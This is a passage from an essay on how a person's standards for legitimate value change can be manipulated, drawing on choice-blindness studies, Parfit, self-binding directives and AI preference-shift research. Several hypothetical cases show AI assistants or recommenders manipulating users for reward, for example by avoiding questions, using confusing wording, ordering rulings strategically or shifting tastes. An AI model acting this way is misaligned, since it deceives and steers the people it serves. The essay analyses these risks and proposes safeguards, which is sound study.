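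A learner can also manipulate the result by not asking. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents to move around a grid containing two parents, money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor", but an agent that asked neither gave the two goals equal weight. The agent learned to avoid the parents and go straight for the money. It scored 4.9 under its own equal weighting, but −0.1 under the goal either parent would have given it. An assistant that treats the altruist's silence as partial permission has the same reason not to ask about her standard.

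An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose half of an assistant's users are easily swayed, know it and want strict standards, while the other half are hard to sway and want lax ones. The assistant has to word its question before it knows which kind of user it has. If it asks clearly, it records the standard each user wants, but if it asks a question full of double negatives, it records the opposite. Half the recorded standards are strict whichever question it asks, so the process is unriggable. But if a lax standard earns the assistant 10 points from an easily swayed user and 3 from anyone else, and a strict one always earns 2, the clear question averages 2.5 points and the confusing one averages 6, so the assistant does best by recording everyone's standard backwards.

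Armstrong proposed a condition in 2015 that rules this out. It requires that the learner's actions not shift the expected result, whichever fact is taken as given. The confusing question violates this condition because it reduces the share of strict standards among easily swayed users from 100 per cent to zero.

Learning a personal standard is harder to make uninfluenceable, because it requires a fact about the altruist's standard that the questions don't affect. If people construct their preferences when asked, as Franklin, Ashton and their co-authors believe, there may be no such fact. The 80 and 30 per cent would then not measure how often each wording gets her standard right, because she would have no standard until she answered.

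Defining "asking" is a further difficulty. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learner that works by asking a parent needs definitions of "asking" and "parent". A learner that asks the altruist needs a definition that excludes leading questions, exhaustion and bribes. That definition is already a standard for legitimate influence, and someone other than the altruist has to write it before she can write her own.

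### Defending answers they never gave

The altruist will sometimes need to look up the standard she wrote, and someone who controls her copy could change it. Experiments on choice blindness suggest that she might not notice. In the experiment that gave the effect its name, people picked the more attractive of two faces and were then shown the other face as if they had chosen it. They often accepted it as their choice and explained why they preferred it.

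Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried this with moral views. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. A paper slip on the clipboard then came away and exposed reversed versions of some statements. A person who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that this should be permitted. Participants then read out and explained three of their answers, two of which were now attached to reversed statements.

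Participants noticed only 47 per cent of the reversed answers, even counting those who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants noticed more reversals when they held strong opinions, but they still missed almost a third where they had chosen the end of the scale.

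About half the participants rated abstract principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated current issues like e-mail surveillance. Participants corrected 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed issues, but the difference was not reliable. A personal standard is more general than most of the values it governs, but participants in this experiment were not reliably better at correcting reversals of the more general statements.

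*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, on whether such changes last. Participants rated their agreement with political proposals from 0 to 100 on a tablet. The software then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only had to confirm their answers, while the others also had to give reasons for them.

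Participants accepted about half of the altered answers in both experiments. When they rated the same proposals again a week later, their ratings were still on the altered side of the midpoint for 41 per cent of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second. Ratings crossed the midpoint for only 12 and 17 per cent of the answers that the researchers had not altered.

These percentages exaggerate the effect, because people tended to accept alterations to views they held less confidently. A fairer comparison includes the altered answers that people corrected. Soon after the alteration, altered answers as a whole had moved about 12 or 13 points further towards the false position than unaltered ones. A week later, the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. The shift was modest, but it happened without anyone giving the participants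 an argument.

Giving reasons for a false answer made the change in people's views larger. Soon after the alteration, their views had moved about 17 points further when they had accepted and only confirmed a false answer than when they had corrected it. When they had also explained the false answer, the difference was about 26 points.

Other studies suggest that the effect varies. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment during a Swedish election in which participants detected no more than 22 per cent of altered replies, and how people intended to vote changed. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) used the same method in Argentina and found no such change. Participants in Argentina were also less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones,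 even when they hadn't detected the alteration, so they may have sensed that something was wrong.

None of these experiments altered a rule about how a person's values may change. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) comes a little closer, because it used false feedback about survey answers to make American voters see themselves, at least momentarily, as more open to competing candidates. An interviewer might loosen the altruist's standard just by telling her that her answers so far had been unusually open-minded.

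Writing the standard down protects the altruist from a faulty memory, but the experiments give reason for caution, because participants trusted a false record over their own memory. In the 2012 experiment and both of the 2018 ones, about 70 per cent of people accepted at least one of two alterations, so someone who changed two of her clauses would have a good chance of getting one past her. She might do better than the participants, since she would have spent longer on her clauses than they spent on a survey. Recording a reason for each clause helps with unforeseen cases, but if someone has already altered the clause, explaining it may lead her to believe it.

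### Small rulings and repeated requests

A manipulator can also change how the altruist reads her standard without changing its text. Armstrong's list includes exploiting words that the learner and the person use differently, and "profit" in the altruist's source clause is such a word. Suppose an assistant helps her apply the clause. It first suggests that a newspaper with advertisements is acceptable, because the journalists aren't writing to sell anything. A video channel with advertisements seems much the same, and so does a sponsored channel, as long as the presenter believes what he says. By the fourth or fifth ruling, she reads the clause as permitting a company to pay sincere people to change her values.

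She might have agreed with each of these rulings on its own, and some of them may be right. The assistant has an advantage because it chooses which cases to raise and in what order. If it had started with a company that pays her friends to praise its products, and moved by small steps towards the newspaper, she might have ended up refusing to read the news. If it also asks her to say why each case is acceptable, she may come to believe the reasons she gives, as participants did in a study by Strandberg and colleagues.

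Amendments to the standard give a manipulator another opportunity, and the altruist can't simply forbid them, because she needed one when she had her child. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". In their example, an AI system can't affect its goal if the goal is whatever someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, but it can write the message itself if the goal is whatever will be in the envelope in an hour. A standard open to amendment resembles the second case, since anyone who can influence the altruist before she next revises it can influence its content.

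Persistence alone may be enough to change a person's standard. Suppose a platform asks a user once a month whether she would like to relax her rule about paid persuasion, and each time there is a 5 per cent chance that she agrees because she is tired or wants the message to go away. The platform keeps asking after each refusal but stops once she agrees, so the chance that her rule survives three years is 0.95<sup>36</sup>, or about 16 per cent. Each request is honest and easy to refuse, and the platform never gives her an argument to assess.

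### When the reviewer has changed too

In all these cases, the altruist could in principle discover what had happened and restore her old rules, but a more thorough manipulator would make sure that she didn't want to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes this as an objection to theories like Frankfurt's. If someone has manipulated or oppressed a person, her reflective judgements may be as tainted as the desires they assess, and appealing to higher-order judgements starts the regress that Watson described.

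The philosopher John Christman responds that a trait or value can be a person's own only if she wouldn't feel alienated from it when she reflected on how it came about. Alienation is stronger than mild regret. It means she would feel and judge that the trait or value had no place in an acceptable story of her life. She need not be able to give the value up. According to a review of Christman's book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his view allows a person to be autonomous while living by deep commitments she has never questioned.

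Christman's test improves on asking the altruist whether she endorses her standard now. Suppose she is content with the lax standard the assistant obtained from her, then learns that the assistant settled on its question because the question made people's standards laxer, which earned the assistant more. If she can't accept a standard with that history as her own, it fails the test, even if she was content with it before she knew.

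But a manipulator could also change how Elsa feels about the way she acquired her values. Her cult might teach her that drugs and psychological techniques are the only way to free people from prejudice, so that she feels grateful when she reflects on how she came to love jazz. Christman therefore requires that nothing distorts the reflection itself. Sleeplessness and terror clearly distort it, but it is less clear whether the cult's teaching about its own methods does, or is just one of the beliefs Elsa reflects with. She could judge this by her own standard, but the cult may already have changed that standard. If someone else judges it, part of her standard's authority comes from outside her.

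Christman argues in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that the kind of autonomy political legitimacy assumes doesn't require more self-knowledge than citizens can generally achieve. That seems right for deciding who may vote, since few people would want to disenfranchise everyone who fails to notice a reversed survey answer. But a safeguard is meant to protect people, and if the altruist doesn't know that someone has changed her standard, treating her as though she did would leave her unprotected.

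The philosopher Alfred Mele is known for cases in which someone covertly implants a person's values. Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, presents one about Beth, a talented student whose professor can't persuade her to give up her hobbies and friendships for her studies. He has neuroscientists secretly change her so that she cares more about school and less about everything else. She is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons for each and stays to study. Her reasoning works normally, but it relies on values that the professor chose.

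In another of Mele's cases, the manipulation makes someone better. Paul is a father who has long identified with his selfish values. While he sleeps, scientists implant in him the values of Pat, who became a devoted father through years of effort, and erase the values that would compete with them. Paul wakes up and concludes that he must have grown tired of his selfishness. On reflection he wholeheartedly embraces his new values and takes out a large loan to pay for his daughter's first year at college.

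Paul might well be glad even if he learned the truth, and would then seem to pass Christman's test. Mele and others with similar views focus on whether a process bypassed the person's capacities to assess, endorse and sustain their values. Pat used those capacities for years, while the scientists bypassed Paul's. Paul's gratitude doesn't change that, so a manipulator can't pass their test just by making the victim grateful.

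The table applies these tests to three ways of giving the altruist a laxer standard.

| | She endorses it afterwards | Christman's test | Mele's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists implant a lax clause while she sleeps | Passes | Fails, if the true story appals her | Fails |
| They also implant approval of their methods | Passes | Passes, unless the approval counts as distortion | Fails |
| An interviewer gets the clause through leading questions | Passes | Depends on whether she minds | Probably passes |

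Mele's test is the hardest to defeat by brain surgery, but it is less useful against the interviewer, because the altruist used her own judgement to answer his questions. Choice blindness is harder to classify because the researchers bypassed participants' judgement when they altered the answers, but part of the change came from participants' own reasoning in defence of the altered answers. A manipulator can get a similar result without implanting anything, for instance by erasing whatever made a person hold on to a rule. Mele's test could cover this if it applied to values a person loses as well as those she gains.

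A slower method would be to shape the capacities themselves. If Elsa had a daughter who grew up in the cult, its teachers would train her to assess values their way. If she later adopted a rule that only those teachers may change her mind, she would be using her capacities, not bypassing them. Every upbringing shapes how a child judges influences, so the test would need a way to tell the cult's education from a good one.

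Applying either historical test also requires facts that the victim usually lacks. Paul's explanation of his change is false, but he has no reason to doubt it, just as the participants who defended altered answers had no reason to suspect the clipboard. Mele's cases show that two people can have the same values, reflect equally well and differ only in how they acquired those values. So the altruist may not be able to tell whether someone has tampered with her standard, however carefully she examines it.

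### When the standard is easier to move than the values

How vulnerable a rule is depends partly on how firmly a person holds it. In Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment, participants' average confidence was 77 out of 100 for the altered answers they corrected and 58 for those they let pass. The altruist, who has given money to strangers every month for years, is probably more confident that strangers matter than that a change in her values should last a year before it counts. Interest in the subject may not make up for low confidence. Participants who were more involved in politics corrected no more alterations than others, although those who did better on three trick arithmetic puzzles corrected more.

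She would also notice some changes sooner than others. If her altruism weakened, she would see it in her bank statements, and her friends at the charity might ask what had happened. But if her rule about paid persuasion disappeared, nothing in her life would look different until someone tried to pay for her opinions, which might take years. Applying the rule to real cases would give her more chances to notice the change.

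Vague rules are also easier to manipulate. A rule against "undue pressure" is much easier to reinterpret without her noticing than a rule against drugs, because it is usually clear whether she has taken a drug. But precise rules need more exceptions, as she found with the antidepressant, and each exception gives a manipulator a chance to ask for an amendment.

The risk is greatest when whoever helps a person write, store or interpret her standard benefits from a lax version. A company that wants her to care less about strangers has to compete with the influence of her friends, her habits and the strangers themselves. But if the same company runs the assistant that keeps her standard, it may have no competition for influence over the standard's content.

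Some of a person's standards for legitimate value change may still be harder to change than the values they protect. A person who watched her brother give his savings and ten years of his life to a cult could be talked out of supporting foreign aid long before she agreed to let a cult change her mind.

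## Ways to protect a standard and what each costs

The altruist may not be able to tell whether someone has tampered with her standard, so she may want protection that doesn't depend on her own judgement at the time. But any protection strong enough to stop a manipulator will sometimes block a change she has good reason to make.

### The Russian and his wife

A vow the altruist makes to herself is weak because she can release herself from it. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who avoids this problem by involving his wife. He is a socialist who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it. He then makes her promise not to consent,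 even if he later changes his mind and asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

In middle age he does lose them. He asks his wife to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. Most people think the person who received a promise can always waive it if he is of sound mind. A smoker who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes can't release the friend by begging, but that is because addiction clouds his judgement. Parfit supposes that the Russian's judgement is clear. If his wife still feels bound, it is because she promised the young man she married, and she doesn't regard the cynic now asking for release as the same man.

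Parfit's view of personal identity makes this way of thinking more plausible, though he doesn't claim that it proves the wife right. He calls two stages of a life connected to the degree that direct psychological links join them, such as memories, lasting character traits, and intentions later carried out. If identity consists in such links, it may be more accurate to describe the husband's life as that of two successive selves.

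The same view also weakens the wife's side of the arrangement. Parfit suggests that a promise may lose its force for the person who made it as her connections to her earlier self weaken. The wife made this promise, so if twenty years have changed her as much as they changed her husband, she may no longer be bound by it, even though he can't release her.

The promise also protects the gift of land but not the ideals behind it, since the husband becomes a cynic anyway. It applies however he changed his mind, so his wife must refuse him whether he has grown greedy or has discovered that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year. Under a promise modelled on a personal standard, she would have to refuse only if his mind had changed in a way he had ruled out, such as through flattery or a taste for luxury. She would then have to judge how it had changed, and a husband who wanted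 his estates back would have a strong incentive to say that he had learned something.

### Self-binding directives

Some psychiatric patients make a similar arrangement, called a self-binding directive or Ulysses contract, in which they consent in advance to compulsory admission or treatment during a future mental health crisis. The second name refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could safely listen to the Sirens. These directives suit conditions such as bipolar disorder, in which people may lose the ability to make sound treatment decisions during an episode and regain it afterwards.

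Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, compare research on these documents in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. A typical directive works roughly as follows:

1. While she is well, a woman with bipolar disorder writes the directive with the professional who treats her. She might say that if she sleeps less than three hours a night for four nights and starts spending her savings, she should go to hospital even if she refuses.
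2. A relative or friend she trusts watches for these signs.
3. When they appear, doctors assess whether she still has mental capacity, meaning the ability to make treatment decisions based on her own fundamental values.
4. If she lacks capacity, the directive overrides her refusal.

A person who writes a self-binding directive cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, gives this as one of the features that distinguish it from an ordinary psychiatric advance directive.

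The Netherlands is one of very few countries whose law provides for self-binding directives. The law dates from 2008 and was replaced in 2020 by a new act on compulsory mental health care. The person making the directive must be at least sixteen, and an independent physician must assess her capacity. The directive must describe the circumstances that call for compulsory treatment, the treatment she wants, its maximum duration and the conditions for stopping it.

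The altruist could copy some of these requirements. A check on her capacity would keep her from adopting rules during a breakdown, and a maximum duration would prevent a permanent veto. But formal safeguards take time. Legal authorisation for treatment under a Dutch directive can take more than four weeks, by which time early warning signs may have become a full episode. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, support the aims of the new act but report that its paperwork takes time away from patients. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) had already argued that too many detailed rules could threaten patients' empowerment. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in a Dutch study also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, note that very few people complete a directive and that professionals rarely provide compulsory care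 based on one.

People with bipolar disorder who answer surveys about the idea seem to like it. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed replies from 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with the condition. When asked whether a person's advance care plan should apply even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness, 77 per cent said definitely or probably yes, 13 per cent were neutral, and 10 per cent said probably or definitely no.

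The charity Bipolar UK invited the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and only 5.6 per cent completed a questionnaire, carers included. Those who did may have been unusually interested in planning ahead. The question also began with the claim that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, and it didn't mention compulsory treatment. So the 77 per cent probably overstates how many people with the condition would sign a directive.

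Gergel and colleagues also analysed the reasons that 565 respondents gave. Of these respondents, 463 (82 per cent) supported the idea, a higher share than among all respondents, partly because undecided people were less likely to give reasons. Of the supporters, 411 said that illness distorts their thinking. One supporter already gave staff permission to detain them and wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Of the 65 opponents, 33 raised practical problems, such as a plan going out of date. Twenty-six said that their thinking during an episode could still be valid, and 26 had objections of principle, for example that overruling a person violates their rights. One opponent described being happy and productive when manic, but expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment anyway.

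Philosophers have asked whether a directive can bind someone who has become, in Parfit's sense, a different self. The patients, relatives and professionals in the studies that Scholten and colleagues compared seldom worried about this. They worried more about practical matters, including the risk that relatives or doctors would pressure the person while she was writing the directive.

Illness gives these directives a justification that the altruist's standard may lack. Most supporters described a clear shift from sound to distorted thinking, whereas the novel would leave her sober, rested and able to argue for egoism. Many had also been through that shift before, and 62 per cent of the 565 had been in hospital for their mental health at least once. A woman who has recovered from four manic episodes has had four chances to judge, once well, what she did while manic, but the altruist has never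 become an egoist and then changed back.

She could still write a directive for changes that resemble a breakdown. If she joins a group that tells her to cut off her family, her sister may freeze her savings for ninety days. If the group were a convent she had joined for reasons her standard allows, she would lose access to her savings for those ninety days. The Russian's arrangement does him far more harm when it goes wrong, because his wife's promise never expires.

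### Asking more than once

Instead of binding her later self, the altruist could let that self amend the standard after confirming the amendment several times. Suppose that someone who presses her to drop a clause gets her to agree half the time. Suppose also that when she sincerely wants a change, she confirms it 80 per cent of the time, because on some days she is tired or unsure. If she has to confirm on three independent occasions, the chances of an amendment passing are:

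- Under pressure: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent
- After a sincere change of mind: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2 per cent

The rule stops most of the pressure, but it also stops almost half the amendments she really wants. Other rules strike the balance differently.

| Confirmations needed | Passes under pressure | Passes if sincere |
|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 50% | 80% |
| Two out of three | 50% | 90% |
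| Three out of three | 12.5% | 51% |
| Five out of six | 11% | 66% |

Requiring two out of three lets sincere changes through easily, but it is no better than a single question against pressure that works half the time. Requiring five out of six does better than three out of three on both counts, because it allows for one bad day, but with two months between questions it takes ten months instead of four.

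These figures hold only if her answers are independent of one another, which is unlikely if she lives with the people pressuring her. If continuous pressure means that, after first agreeing, she has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing again each time, the chance of three confirmations is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 40.5 per cent. If the pressure makes her repeat her first answer every time, the chance is 50 per cent, and the extra questions give no added protection.

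Leaving more time between questions helps if the influence fades. But the moral shifts in Teng and colleagues' experiment lasted at least two weeks, so three confirmations in that time could measure the same influence three times. She could also answer in different places, away from whoever proposed the change. That would be sensible if a cult had proposed it, but it would be cruel to make a mother leave her baby for a month to prove that she still loves it.

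Repeated requests are a threat here too. If a company gets a fresh attempt every three months and each has a 12.5 per cent chance of success, it has about an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three years (1 − 0.875<sup>12</sup>). So she also needs a rule that a rejected amendment can't be proposed again for, say, two years. That rule will sometimes block a sincere change that failed because she was tired.

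Requiring confirmation only for amendments that loosen the standard would not protect Elsa from her cult, which would rather tighten hers. The cult would want her to adopt a rule that nobody outside the group may change her mind, and because that rule tightens the standard, a single moment of agreement would be enough.

### A rule for changing the rules

Someone might persuade the altruist to drop the rule that requires three confirmations. She could write a second rule about how to amend the first, but then she would need a third to protect the second. Each extra rule makes her harder to manipulate, but the newest rule is always unprotected.

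A person can avoid an endless series of rules for changing rules by including a clause that applies to itself, such as "Any amendment to this standard, including this clause, needs three confirmations." But the clause doesn't justify choosing three, or trusting confirmation at all, and if she doubts it, she will be tempted to look for a better rule to judge it by.

Carlsmith found this temptation hard to resist when he tried to specify an ideal process of reflection. He imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, while another ten copies check every step. But a hundred copies seem better than ten, a billion years seem better than a thousand, and the checkers' work might need checking too. Wherever he stops, the last step might contain a mistake that one more check would have caught.

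He was looking for a process whose verdict would *settle* what is valuable for him, which he distinguishes from one that is merely better than the alternatives. A safeguard only has to be better than the alternatives, so the altruist can stop when another check isn't worth doing. If there are 100 mistakes and each review finds half of those remaining, the first review finds 50, while the fifth finds about 3 and takes just as long.

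A similar regress runs backwards. If a rule had authority only because an earlier rule approved it, neither her first rules nor anything she built on them would have any. Robert Noggle answers this kind of argument in *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005). A self can't create itself out of nothing, so it has to start with elements it didn't choose, such as the attachments and convictions of early childhood. Noggle argues that these can still be a person's own because they make up the self that makes later choices. Changes can then be authentic if they arise from that self in the right way.

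The altruist can therefore start from her distrust of paid persuasion. It may come from growing up with a father who sold insurance, and it can be hers even though no earlier rule of hers approved it. But Elsa's daughter, who grew up in the cult, also started from convictions she did not choose. Noggle's argument explains how either woman can have a self of her own, but it doesn't settle whether the rules she started with are any good.

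The altruist must also decide how hard her highest rule should be to change. She risks drift if changing it is too easy and lock-in if changing it is nearly impossible.

### Asking a friend

A friend can notice changes that the altruist has missed, as the trusted person in a self-binding directive does. The friend also remembers what the altruist used to think, which makes it harder for someone to alter her written standard unnoticed.

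But a guard has power over her and may misuse it. One respondent who opposed self-binding directives in Gergel and colleagues' survey had a controlling family and was afraid of making a permanent commitment. Scholten and colleagues suggest involving a neutral person, such as a peer support worker, in drafting the directive. The altruist could also divide the job, so that her sister watches for warning signs and a friend decides what to do about them.

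Choosing the friend is difficult. Someone from her old charity would quickly notice if she stopped caring about strangers, but might treat any loss of altruism as a breakdown. A friend who never shared her altruism would judge the change more calmly but might not notice it for years. Asking several people helps only if they are likely to make different mistakes, and three friends from the same charity probably aren't.

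She can limit the damage by letting a friend delay a change but not forbid it. She loses a few months if the friend is wrong, but if the friend is right, the influence may wear off in that time. A delay would not protect her from the novel's influence, which shows no sign of fading.

### Removing the reward for changing people

Another approach is to design AI systems that gain less by changing their users. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt propose one method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). Designers first mark part of the world, such as a user's preferences, as delicate. They then trace the causal paths from the system's actions to its reward and train the system to ignore any reward that comes through the delicate part.

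Suppose a platform earns a point for every hour the altruist watches. It can show her documentaries, which she would watch for 5 hours this month and 5 next month, or angry political clips. She would watch only 4 hours of the clips this month, but they would give her a taste for outrage, so she would watch 12 hours next month instead of the 5 she would have watched had her tastes not changed.

| | Documentaries | Angry clips |
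|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 12 = 16 |
| Score that ignores the path through her tastes | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

An ordinary system shows her the clips, while a system with a path-specific objective shows her the documentaries. But if she had watched 6 hours of clips in the first month, the clips would have scored 11, and the second system would have shown them too, changing her tastes just as much. The method removes one incentive to change her tastes but does not prevent the change.

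In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and three co-authors try to limit the change itself. They use records of past behaviour to train a model that predicts how a new recommender system would shift its users' preferences. They define a range of safe shifts, such as those that would happen without the system's interference, and penalise the recommender for going outside it. In tests with simulated users, this avoided manipulative behaviour while keeping the users engaged.

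Suppose the clips would move the altruist's tastes 7 units away from their natural course and the documentaries would move them 1 unit. With a penalty of 2 points per unit, the clips' score falls from 16 to 2 and the documentaries' from 10 to 8. But the penalty would also make the system less likely to show cooking clips to a man who wants to like mushrooms.

The later paper by Carroll and colleagues, which contains the example of Bob, compares eight possible objectives for an AI system. It places both of these proposals close to one called natural shifts reward, which maximises the expected total, over time, of

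Σ<sub>θ</sub> *P*(θ<sub>*t*</sub> = θ | inaction) × *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>).

The objective scores the system's actions at each time *t* by the values the person would have had at that time without the system. If that person could have turned out in several ways, each version counts in proportion to its probability. This reduces the lock-in caused by Charlie's therapy chatbot, which served only his initial values. If he would have come to question his unhealthy thoughts after a year anyway, the chatbot would have an incentive to stop encouraging them at about that time, but not to help him question them sooner. The system could also still push the would-be poet into a life he will hate, because he would have kept his ambition without it.

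Carroll and colleagues also try forbidding any departure from the natural course. In most of their examples, this prevents the system from doing anything. All eight objectives they examine either encourage some unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful.

It is also unclear what the natural course is. In practice, the 2022 method compares a recommender with one that picks items at random. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* calls the reasoning promising but the execution lacking. Even a perfect forecast of life without the system would include every other influence on the person, which for Elsa means whatever the cult does to her next.

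### Feedback on how a system learns

A designer could replace the natural course with the altruist's own standard and penalise only the changes that standard forbids. The system would then have to learn her standard, and the learning process might be riggable, because the system could get a laxer standard by choosing which questions to ask.

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), the AI researcher Abram Demski proposes a way to object to this, which is to let people give a system feedback on its learning process as well as its results. The altruist could comment on an outcome by telling the system not to show her a certain video. She could correct how it interprets her by telling it not to treat what she watches at three in the morning as a sign of what she wants. And she could correct how it learns by telling it not to choose questions for the answers they are likely to produce.

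The last kind of feedback resembles her preference-change preferences, and would help with the assistant that asked how open she was to seeing things differently. She might have no complaint about the standard it recorded, since she did give those answers, but if she could comment on the process, she could object to how the assistant picked its question.

Demski doesn't treat any level of feedback as perfect. The system may reinterpret her earlier comments in the light of later ones, including her comments about how to interpret comments. This brings back the regress. The proposal is a research agenda, and he hopes a system could learn general lessons that apply at every level, so that nobody has to teach each one separately. But as with amendments to her standard, openness to feedback probably makes the process riggable, and a manipulator could give feedback through her too. She would also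 need a way to see why the system asked what it did, since she can't object to a motive hidden from her.

### AI guards and self-chosen filters

An AI system could also protect the altruist from other influences. It might check claims faster than she can, find out who paid for a video, or notice that her rulings on sponsored channels have become more lenient. It could apply the bounded-influence rule from *Constructive Alignment* to other companies' systems, but it would need to estimate effects that those companies may have reason to hide.

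If the guard only labels suspicious material, she keeps control but gets limited protection, since warnings don't reliably help. Blocking the material would protect her better, but it would make the guard's mistakes harder for her to notice.

Suppose she comes across 1,000 items a month, and 10 of them would change her in ways her standard forbids. A guard catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the other 990. It blocks about 59 items in total, of which about 50 were acceptable. She couldn't tell this from what she sees. She could ask a friend to read a random sample of the blocked items, but that would expose the friend to them and reveal what she had tried to read.

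A guard that made no mistakes could still be harmful. The AI researcher Beth Barnes warned in *Risks from AI Persuasion* (2021) that filters people choose for themselves can entrench ideologies. People choose a filter based on their current values, and the filter can then remove whatever might have led them to choose differently. An ideology whose followers use such a filter has an advantage over one whose followers read freely.

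Suppose the man who despises foreigners and accepts moral arguments only from his countrymen has a 10 per cent chance each year of coming across something that would change his mind, such as a foreign novel or a kind neighbour's blog. Over ten years, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 per cent. If a guard applies the man's standard, as he asked, and blocks 95 per cent of these encounters, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

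The altruist could reduce this danger by adding a clause that tells her guard to show her, once a year, the best case against one of her values from sources her other clauses allow. The man would probably not adopt such a clause. If the guard's designers imposed it on him, they would override his standard, and they could choose which opposing arguments he saw.

Ammann's condition that people stay able to slow, stop or redirect a change also applies to the guard, so the altruist should be able to dismiss the guard. If she can do that with one word, a manipulator only has to get her to say it, but a six-month delay would give a guard that has begun to serve someone else time to change her mind.
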